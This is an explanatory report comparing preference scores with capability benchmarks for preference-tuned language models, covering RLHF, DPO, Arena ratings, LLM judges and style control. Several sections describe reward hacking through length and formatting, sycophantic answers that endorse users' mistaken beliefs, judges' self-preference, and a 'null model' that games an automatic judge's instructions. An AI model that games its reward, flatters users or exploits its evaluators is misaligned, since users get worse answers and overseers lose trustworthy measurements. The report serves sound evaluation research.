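# Preference scores and capability benchmarks: checking whether a tuned language model has improved or only sounds more helpful

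## What do preference scores and capability benchmarks each measure?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Before releasing one as an assistant, a company usually trains it further on judgments of which of two answers is better. This step is called preference tuning, and the judgments come from people or from another language model used in their place. Developers then have two main ways to check whether the tuning worked. A preference metric is a score based on more judgments of the same kind, such as how often raters choose the tuned model's answers over another model's. A capability benchmark is a set of tasks with known correct answers or an automatic check, and the score is the share the model gets right.

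Raters respond to a confident tone, a tidy list or a longer explanation as well as to the truth of an answer, so a model's preference score can rise while its benchmark score stays the same or falls. Checking whether the model has really improved requires both scores for the tuned model and for the model just before preference tuning (the starting model).

### The training stages

Developers first pretrain the model by running it over a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting its parameters so that it gives higher probability to the words that come next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next word of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

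InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI built from its pretrained model GPT-3. The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate written examples of good answers. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts, with examples from a team of about 40 contractors. In the third stage, preference tuning, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs of answers per prompt.

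Later training recipes vary in the order of their stages and in who rates the responses. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, worked with Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published separate versions after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning, and after a last round of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. In a study of its preference tuning, the starting model is the version after supervised fine-tuning. The preferences in training data may come from models as well as people. Zamaraeva and colleagues note that, among the common open datasets, human raters supplied the judgments for HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4-class models supplied them for UltraFeedback and Tülu 3's own data.

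### Learning from comparisons

Most preference tuning rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a numerical reward r(x, y), and that the gap between two rewards fixes the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

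If two answers have equal rewards, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. If one reward is higher by 1, that answer's chance is 73%, whether the rewards are 3 and 2 or 103 and 102. Because each answer has a single reward, the model cannot represent circular preferences, in which raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, notes that human preferences are circular when different attributes decide different comparisons.

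Developers can't observe the rewards directly, so they train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer changed to output one number. For each pair of answers, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(x, w) − r(x, l)), where w is the answer the rater chose and l is the other answer. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy affects the reward only so far as raters notice it and care about it. That depends partly on their instructions. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The training data was also noisy, since the contractors who produced it agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

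In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Writing π(y|x) for the probability that the tuned model gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) for the starting model's probability, training maximises

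average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)], summed over all possible answers y

The second quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the tuned model's answers, of the logarithm of the factor by which tuning has changed each answer's probability. It is zero when the tuned and original models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

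*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out the known solution to this trade-off: the best tuned model has π(y|x) proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). For example, if the starting model gives each of two possible answers 50% and the reward model scores the first 1.39 points higher, the split with β = 1 becomes 80 to 20, at a KL divergence of 0.19. Halving β makes it 94 to 6. The reward model learned from answers like the starting model's and is less reliable on unfamiliar ones, so the penalty keeps training near the answers it can score more reliably. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

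Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rearranging the solution above gives the reward in terms of the two language models:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the last term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on pairs of answers:

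−log σ(β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)])

Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the other, with the strongest push on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The starting model still constrains the tuned model, though more loosely. Raheja and Pochhi observe that DPO guarantees the KL constraint only at the optimum and does not actively enforce it during training, and they say this is why DPO overfits more easily.

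### Win rates and Arena scores

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to a rival's, and evaluators commonly count a tie as half a win. It depends on the rival as well as the model. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. When the researchers began GPT-3's prompts with examples that helped it follow instructions, InstructGPT's win rate fell to 71%.

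An Arena score puts many models on one scale. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, where a visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. To turn votes into scores, the operators again fit the Bradley–Terry model, but with one coefficient per model instead of one reward per answer. They previously used Elo, the rating system from chess, but switched because the Bradley–Terry coefficients have better statistical properties. Under Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes before its score appears. The fitting procedure also reweights the votes to correct for some pairs of models meeting more often than others.

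The published numbers keep the chess scale, on which a gap of Δ points corresponds to

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

For Δ = 100, the power of ten is 10^(−0.25), or about 0.562, and 1 / 1.562 is 0.64, so a model 100 points ahead should win 64% of the time. If a tie counts as half a win, 64% could mean 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred comparisons, or 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses. A 20-point lead gives an expected win rate of 53%, so small gaps mean little.

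Arena scores are also purely relative. When Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) fitted ratings to 1.8 million Arena votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, they counted "both are bad" as half a win for each side, the same as a tie, so two useless answers affect the ratings just as two excellent ones would. They also followed pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. Voters became harder to satisfy, and the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when the votes were densest, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so a relative score did not reflect the change in voters' standards.

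Human votes are slow and costly to collect, so many developers use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to say which of two answers is better. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, set out the steps of one popular judge-based test, Arena-Hard-Auto:

- The tested model answers 500 questions, and so does a fixed baseline model, an early version of GPT-4.
- For each question the judge writes its own answer first, then compares the two answers on a five-point scale.
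- The judge sees each pair twice with the order swapped, because judges can favour a position.
- A Bradley–Terry fit turns the resulting 1,000 judgments into a win rate over the baseline.

If preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, the choice of a fixed baseline can change the ranking. A judge may also favour answers that resemble its own. *JudgeArena* (2026) therefore describes an alternative in which an LLM judge replaces the human voters on 2,000 existing Arena battles among 20 models, and the same formula converts its votes into Arena-style scores.

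### How a benchmark is scored

A capability benchmark checks each answer against an external reference, such as an answer key. An invented example is the multiple-choice question "Which gas makes up most of dry air?", with the options (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) argon. The correct answer in the key is C. A program reads the letter from the model's output and records 1 for C and 0 for anything else. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average, so evaluators compare scores with that baseline.

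An open-ended item has no options to choose from. It might ask how many minutes it takes for a tank that holds 240 litres and drains at 15 litres a minute to be a quarter full. The model may write two words or two pages of working, but the program checks only the final number, 12. For a programming task, the program runs the model's code against test cases. Style has little effect on the score, but it can have some. If tuning leads a model to put its answer in a closing paragraph, the program may fail to find it and mark a right answer wrong.

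This objectivity limits what benchmarks can measure. Chiang and colleagues object that fixed question sets can leak into training data and miss people's open-ended use of assistants, and that many complex tasks have no definitive correct answer. The InstructGPT data support the point about open-ended use. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

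The two kinds of score rank models differently. Feuer and colleagues compared eight leading models on two benchmarks with answer keys, LiveBench and HELM, and on two preference metrics, Arena-Hard-Auto and Chatbot Arena. The correlation was 0.94 between the two benchmarks and 0.81 between the two preference metrics, but only 0.40 to 0.68 between a benchmark and a preference metric. With only eight models, these correlations are rough estimates, and they don't show which kind of score is more trustworthy for a given purpose.

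### Style overfitting

Preference scores and capability benchmarks can disagree about the same pair of answers. Suppose a user asks how long savings take to double at 6% compound interest. The first answer compliments the question, then gives three steps in bold: the money must grow by 100%, it grows by 6% a year, and 100 ÷ 6 is about 16.7 years. It ends with an encouraging remark about planning ahead. The second answer is "About 12 years." The second is correct, because the first ignores the interest earned on earlier interest. A benchmark scores the first answer 0 and the second 1. A voter who doesn't check the arithmetic may well prefer the first, which is reasonable because only that answer shows its working. If seven in ten voters choose it, its win rate is 70%.

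Style features are properties of an answer that can change without changing its factual claims, such as length, lists, bold text, tone and expressed confidence. Style overfitting is a gain on a preference metric that comes from style features while accuracy stays flat or falls. Evaluators need evidence for both parts of this definition. A flat benchmark score does not show that style caused the preference gain, so they also use style control, a statistical adjustment for style features. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, first applied it to answer length, headers, bold text and lists. Feuer and colleagues use the related term "stylistic reward hacking" for the verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers that took a small tuned model above GPT-4 in an LLM judge's ranking.

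Ordinary overfitting is a different problem, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same kind. The standard test is to check the model on examples held back from training. InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass when its developers shuffled all the pairs together, and they fixed this by processing all the pairs from each prompt as a unit. The supervised model also overfitted after one pass, as measured by its loss on held-back demonstrations, but further passes kept raising both its reward score and its human ratings.

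The researchers also checked whether InstructGPT had only learned the tastes of the contractors who supplied its training data, by hiring new raters who had supplied none. The new raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. That result is evidence against overfitting to particular raters, but it cannot rule out overfitting to style, because the new raters may like the same confident tone and tidy lists. Preference tests with new raters cannot detect a bias that all the raters share, so only checking whether the answers are correct can reveal a resulting loss of accuracy.

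## Why does training on preferences reward style?

A rater comparing two answers can see immediately which is longer, tidier or more agreeable, but judging which is correct takes knowledge and time that the rater may not have. Raters therefore tend to choose answers with these stylistic traits. A reward model trained on their choices learns to give such answers higher scores, and optimising the language model for those scores makes the traits more common in its answers, often far more so than the raters' mild preference would suggest.

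### From the raters' choices to the reward model

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the preference for long answers to this gap in effort. Raters often find complex answers hard to evaluate, and a long answer looks thorough. Even conscientious raters can show this bias when a question is outside their expertise.

An invented example shows how the bias reaches the reward model. Suppose every comparison pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one, and one of the two is well formatted while the other is plain. The formatted answer is correct in half the pairs. Raters check the facts in 40% of comparisons and choose the correct answer in all of those. In the other 60%, they judge by appearance and choose the formatted answer 70% of the time. The formatted answer then wins 82% of the time when it is correct and 42% when it is wrong.

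A Bradley–Terry reward model can match both percentages exactly by adding 0.92 to the reward for a correct answer and 0.60 for a formatted one. The larger bonus for correctness is one reason tuning on imperfect preferences can also improve accuracy. But the formatting bonus carries over more reliably to new questions, because any reward model can detect bullet points, while recognising a correct answer requires some knowledge of the subject. Where the reward model lacks that knowledge, only the formatting bonus remains. The language model can likewise format every answer, but can answer correctly only where it has the necessary knowledge or skill.

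Tuning then enlarges the bias. Under the formula in the previous section, it multiplies the odds of a formatted answer over an equally accurate plain one by exp(0.60/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the starting model formats half its answers, tuning with β = 0.2 raises the share to 95%, although even the raters who ignored the facts chose the formatted answer only 70% of the time. With no penalty, the model that maximises reward gives all its probability to the single highest-reward answer, even if raters only narrowly preferred it. Raheja and Pochhi discuss this outcome as preference collapse.

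### Length, formatting and agreement

Researchers have studied length more than any other style feature. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that answers grew steadily longer during training against reward models, and that the extra length accounted for a large part of the gains. Even a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, the added text included repeated statements, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. The survey also reports Zheng and colleagues' finding that process reward models, which score the individual steps of a chain of reasoning, gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

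A reward model can learn to favour long answers from data in which long answers are better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe two ways this could happen. In the first, extra length improves every answer in the training data, and the reward model extends the pattern to lengths outside that data, where more text no longer helps. In the second, informative answers happen to be long, so the reward model uses length as a sign of information, even though padding adds none. In either case, the reward model could do well on held-back comparisons and still reward padding during training. The researchers had seen this result in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions for which short ones would have been better.

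Formatting has a similar effect. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found that human raters, GPT-4 and high-ranking reward models all favoured lists, bold text, links and emojis. When they deliberately added biased comparisons to a reward model's training data, less than 1% was enough to create a marked format bias. A developer who removes most of the biased pairs may therefore still get a biased reward model. DPO and simply selecting the highest-scoring answer both exploited the bias, because changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its content.

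Agreement with the user is a more serious problem than format because it can lead an assistant to endorse a user's mistaken belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed existing human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also found that people and reward models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

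In their survey, Wang and colleagues distinguish stock phrases such as "you're right that" from answers that argue for the user's belief and omit the evidence against it. They expect simple penalties to remove the phrases but not the slanted arguments. They also describe a test by Pandey and colleagues in which twelve models had to choose between fixed alternatives, and the larger models were more sycophantic. Wang and colleagues attribute this to more capable models being better at inferring what the user already thinks. Models of different sizes also tend to differ in their training, so this comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from preference tuning.

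### A worked example of overoptimisation

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) gives an example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Answer 1 is good, answer 2 is mediocre, and answer 3 is poor but rare. The proxy reward, the score that training uses, is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature on which answer 3 scores far above the others. An emphatic, heavily formatted style could be such a feature.

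| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True quality | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spurious feature | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Proxy reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Tuning reweights these answers by exp(reward/β), as before, and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. Gans calculates mean true quality only before tuning, where it is 0.743, and in the limit as β approaches zero, where it is 0.4. We calculated the three tuned rows below from his numbers.

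| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| β = 0.05 | 89.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| β = 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| β = 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |

At first the tuning helps. Answers 1 and 2 have nearly all the probability, and the reward ranks them correctly, so probability shifts from answer 2, which is mediocre, to answer 1, which is good. Once answer 2 has almost disappeared, probability shifts mainly between answers 1 and 3, which the reward ranks in the wrong order. The error is only 0.02, but the formula divides it by β, so at β = 0.005 it multiplies the odds of answer 3 over answer 1 by e⁴, or about 55. True quality peaks at roughly 0.86 near β = 0.035 and drops below its starting level once β is less than about 0.008.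 The mean proxy reward keeps rising as β falls, so a developer watching only that number would miss the decline in quality.

A routine check of the reward model would also have missed the problem. If a tester draws pairs of different answers from the starting model, the reward is higher for the better answer 92% of the time, because answer 3 is rare. The reward model wrongly scores answer 3 above both other answers, but these two errors become important only after training has made answer 3 common.

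### The measured curves

Tracing such a curve in a real language model requires measuring true quality at many points, and human judgments are expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, or "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score.

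They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged, draws n answers from it, and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both they measured the distance from the starting model as d = √KL(π ‖ π₀). For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for a thousand samples and 10.0 for sixty thousand. With the starting model's average gold score set to zero, the gold score R followed these curves:

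- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but this report already uses β for the KL penalty.) In both formulas, a sets the early gain and b sets how fast the gain erodes. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting model, where it implies an infinitely steep gain.

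Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying different ones on their data, so a formula might fit only the data used to choose it. To test the best-of-n formula, they settled on it using results for up to 1,000 samples before running the experiment up to 60,000. It predicted the gold scores well.

Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so they allowed more optimisation before quality fell. More preference data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the experiments did not produce an explicit law for the amount of data. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The experiments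 covered only those two sizes.

The KL penalty gave less protection than its purpose suggests. In these experiments it made training settle closer to the starting model, much as stopping early would, but it did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from that model. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

Random error in the reward is not enough to explain the downturn. Suppose the proxy is true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. Then each point gained on the proxy brings an expected quality gain of

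Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, half the apparent improvement is real. The real share is always positive, so this noise makes the proxy overstate progress but never lowers quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to optimisation producing answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. On this account, ordinary disagreement between raters is less dangerous than a consistent preference for length or formatting.

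The experiment does not test how closely raters' choices follow the truth. The gold model was trained on contractors' preferences, so if the contractors liked long, confident answers, it could give those answers higher scores too. The researchers acknowledge that they could not capture the errors raters make when they choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Accuracy could therefore start to fall before the gold score does.

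### The same pattern without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it learns from the same preference data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested it alongside two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same pairs. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven settings of β for each combination of method and size. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

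With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. Under loose constraints, performance peaked after only a quarter of the training data, so repeated passes over the same examples cannot have caused the decline. The smallest model began to deteriorate almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula. The data are therefore good evidence that win rates rise and then fall, but only weak evidence for that particular formula.

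DPO leaves out the reward model, but this does not solve the problem, partly because DPO still fits an implicit reward to the raters' choices. That reward is based on the ratio between the tuned and starting models' probabilities. DPO's loss also depends only on the two answers in each training pair, so it can be low even if the model has moved probability to answers that no rater has seen.

Rafailov and colleagues tested how far length drove this implicit reward by having each model answer new prompts, then fitting a straight line relating the logarithm of the probability ratio to answer length. Length explained more of the variation in smaller models and in models kept close to their starting point. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features. Correcting for length in the training objective changed how win rate varied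 with distance from the starting point, but it did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse. Length is therefore only one of the ways the models overoptimised.

GPT-4 judged these summaries, so the win rate is itself a preference metric. In one respect this makes the decline more striking, since it was large enough to show up despite the judge's own stylistic biases. But such judges can underweight factual errors, so the win rate could still miss a loss of accuracy.

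### When an imperfect reward does no harm

Wang and colleagues overstate the case when they call the eventual decline "a structural guarantee" of optimising a simplified objective. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a counterexample in which the proxy equals true quality plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the answers are in the right order, so choosing the highest-scoring one never lowers expected quality. The constant also has no effect on the tuning formula, because it multiplies every answer's weight by the same amount.

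Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved a more general result for best-of-n and some similar methods. As optimisation gets stronger, the average true reward changes direction at most once, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem allows all four patterns, although the paper describes the rise and then fall as inevitable for a broad class of methods. Which pattern occurs depends on how the proxy relates to true quality.

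Wahi also uses a calculation with five possible answers and no language model to show that the outcome depends on which answers the proxy overrates. The starting model's mean true quality is 0.31. In one version, the proxy overrates two poor answers that are initially rare. Tuning by the same exponential formula first raises mean quality to 0.67, but by β = 0.05 it has dropped to 0.40. In the other version, the largest error is on a worthless answer that the model already gives half the time, and quality falls from the start. A KL penalty cannot prevent the second kind of damage merely by keeping the model close to its starting point, because the overrated answer is already common there.

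In all these cases, the exponential formula implies that as 1/β increases, mean true quality changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy reward and true quality across the model's current answers. The covariance is positive when higher-scoring answers tend to be better. In Gans's example, it starts positive and turns negative once the mediocre answer has nearly gone. With a constant error, it can never be negative. Rewarding lists need not harm accuracy if answers with lists are as accurate as the others. Accuracy can fall when the answers that score highest for style are more often wrong, and training can create this problem by making rare answers common.

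Quality can also stay the same while the score rises. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic optimiser rewrote a model's instructions to score better with an LLM judge. After one rewrite adopted the judge's favoured vocabulary, the pass rate for the model's stated reasons rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision in identifying defects did not change. Only the prompt changed, so the cause was optimising against the judge rather than training in particular.

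Accuracy may fall even when the reward has no spurious component. Raters may value both clarity and accuracy in their own right, while a benchmark counts only accuracy. Gans analyses this as training with one weighting of these qualities and testing with another. If the two weightings favour different answers, optimising hard enough for the first gives a worse result on the second than choosing the best available answer for the second directly. The tuned model may therefore be exactly what the raters wanted and still be less accurate than it could have been.

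## How much of a preference score is style?

The share of a preference score that comes from style depends on the rater, the models and the definition of style. Some researchers estimate it by rewriting an answer in a different style and measuring how much its score changes. Others collect many votes and use a regression to separate the effect of style features from the effect of the model. Rewriting gives clearer evidence of cause, but the best-known rewriting experiment used an LLM judge, while the regressions use votes from Arena's human visitors.

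### Rewriting the same answers

Feuer and colleagues ran their rewriting experiment on Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge-based test with 500 questions. They started from the answers of their top-scoring model, a small Llama 3 model trained on a dataset called Magpie and then tuned with DPO. GPT-4o mini rewrote every answer in three ways: bland and repetitive, as short as possible, and sarcastic and irritating. They told it not to change or remove any factual claim. For a fourth version, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer, such as by turning "always" into "never". GPT-4o mini then judged all four versions.

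| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

These losses are relative to the original score, so a model with a 50% win rate would fall to 43.5% with a factual error in every answer, to 18.5% with compressed answers, and to 2% with sarcastic ones. The judge's instructions listed correctness among the criteria, so they don't fully explain the weight it gave to style.

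The table does not show that the judge weights tone seven times as heavily as truth, because the sarcastic rewrite changed every sentence, while the factual edit changed one claim in a long answer. Many people would also reject an assistant that insulted them, and shortening an answer can remove useful explanation even if it keeps every claim. The result for factual errors is informative on its own. Adding a serious mistake to every answer lowered the score by about an eighth, whereas the score on a benchmark that asked about those facts would have dropped to zero.

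Human raters are similarly lenient. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and LLM judges to rate deliberately flawed answers. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to rate five criteria as well as give an overall score. Across the tested models, the average correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

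The high correlation for style is weaker evidence than the rewriting experiment. The same judge gave both ratings, so a good overall impression could have raised the style rating rather than the reverse. Models that write well also tend to know more, which may explain why correctness has a high correlation too. The correlation does show that the judges' style ratings contained almost no information that their overall verdicts lacked.

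### Preference tuning on SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench to compare judges' verdicts with accuracy. It combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers, and its roughly 152,000 test items cover world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The weak correlations among eight leading models had already suggested a gap between verdicts and accuracy, but those models differed in size, data and training. SOS-Bench let the researchers make a closer comparison by testing the same small Llama 3 models before and after DPO.

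The researchers took models fine-tuned on three datasets and tuned each one with direct preference optimization (DPO) on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. Each cell below gives the scores before and after DPO.

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
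| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

The preference score rose by half in one case and more than doubled in the other two, while world knowledge scores fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points. Each knowledge score has a 95% margin of about half a point, so the losses of 1.8 points are unlikely to be due to chance. The margins for instruction following are about 3.5 points, too wide to tell whether it changed. Safety clearly improved for the Magpie model.

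The differences between rows are even larger. The Tülu model before DPO scored higher than the Magpie model after DPO in all three benchmark groups, although their margins for instruction following overlap. But the judge gave the Magpie model a win rate of 40.8 and the Tülu model 4.3. A developer who chose by win rate alone would have picked the model with lower knowledge and safety scores.

This experiment covers small models, one preference dataset and mainly one tuning method. Some alternatives to DPO, notably ORPO, did better, but none improved on the starting model in every benchmark group. The developers of Alibaba's Qwen models reported the same trade-off. *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 post in the Interconnects newsletter, quotes their note that DPO improved human preference evaluations but degraded benchmark results.

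The size of the fine-tuning dataset was the best predictor of all three benchmark scores, but Arena-Hard-Auto scores did not track it. The judge also ranked the models in much the same order when the researchers replaced the test's carefully filtered questions with posts from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians. A consistent style would produce that stability, though general ability could also contribute.

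### Newer judges and their own answers

The judges in these experiments are old by 2026 standards. Newer models have broader knowledge, so they may catch more of the factual errors that GPT-4o mini missed. But in September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans choose them. At that rate, if people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, the model would choose them in 68% when acting as judge.

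A strong model might prefer its own answers because they are better, so human votes are a useful baseline. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) observed that earlier work had relied mainly on subjective tasks, which have no answer key to show whether a model's preference for its own answers reflects bias or better answers. Part of the apparent bias may also be ordinary error, since a judge that could not solve a problem is likely to misjudge any answer to it, including its own. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a baseline for such errors, and only 51% of earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

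The bias can also extend to models related to the judge. Developers often train a small model on text written by a larger one, and the small model picks up the larger one's habits. *Preference Leakage* (Li et al., 2026) found that judges favoured models trained on data from the judge itself or from another model in its family. Li et al. consider this bias harder to detect than those already known. It matters for preference tuning because the same company's models may write the training answers, choose the preferred ones and judge the tuned model.

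An automatic judge can even give a high score to a model that returns the same text whatever the user asks. In 2024, Zheng, Pang and colleagues built such a "null model", and wrote its text to exploit the format of the judge's instructions so that the judge misread what it was comparing. The null model reached higher win rates than most real models on several popular tests, including one that corrects for length. Ordinary preference tuning is unlikely to produce such a text, because the text contains nothing a user would want. But the attack shows that a high win rate from an automatic judge doesn't guarantee a useful answer, and that correcting for length leaves other weaknesses open.

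### Style control step by step

Arena's operators could not rewrite the answers in votes that people had already cast, so they adjusted for style with a regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the method. For each comparison between model A and model B, it works as follows:

1. Count the tokens (words or pieces of words), headers, bold passages and lists in each answer.
2. For each feature, calculate the relative difference (A − B) / (A + B). For answers of 520 and 500 tokens it is 0.02, and for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 0.33, although both gaps are 20 tokens.
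3. Rescale each difference by its typical size, the standard deviation, so that the effects of different features are comparable. Call the results z₁ to z₄.
4. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes with four added terms:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here s_A and s_B are the models' adjusted scores, and each γ is the effect of one style feature. The regression estimates all of them together. When two answers have equal style features, every z is zero and only the scores remain. The difference between two adjusted scores therefore estimates how often voters would prefer A if both models wrote answers of the same length and formatting.

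The estimated effects were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. For two equally strong models, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the expected win rate from 50% to 56%, equivalent to about 43 points on the Arena scale. The same advantage in lists adds about 5 points.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes and A's answers are always longer by one standard deviation. The 60% corresponds to a value of 0.405 inside σ. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, so the adjusted win rate is 54%. Length accounts for more than half of A's lead.

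The small effects for formatting need careful interpretation because the regression also includes length. When LMSYS left length out, the effect of lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Long answers contain more lists, so a regression that includes both features attributes most of their shared effect to length. The 0.031 is the effect of lists among answers of the same length.

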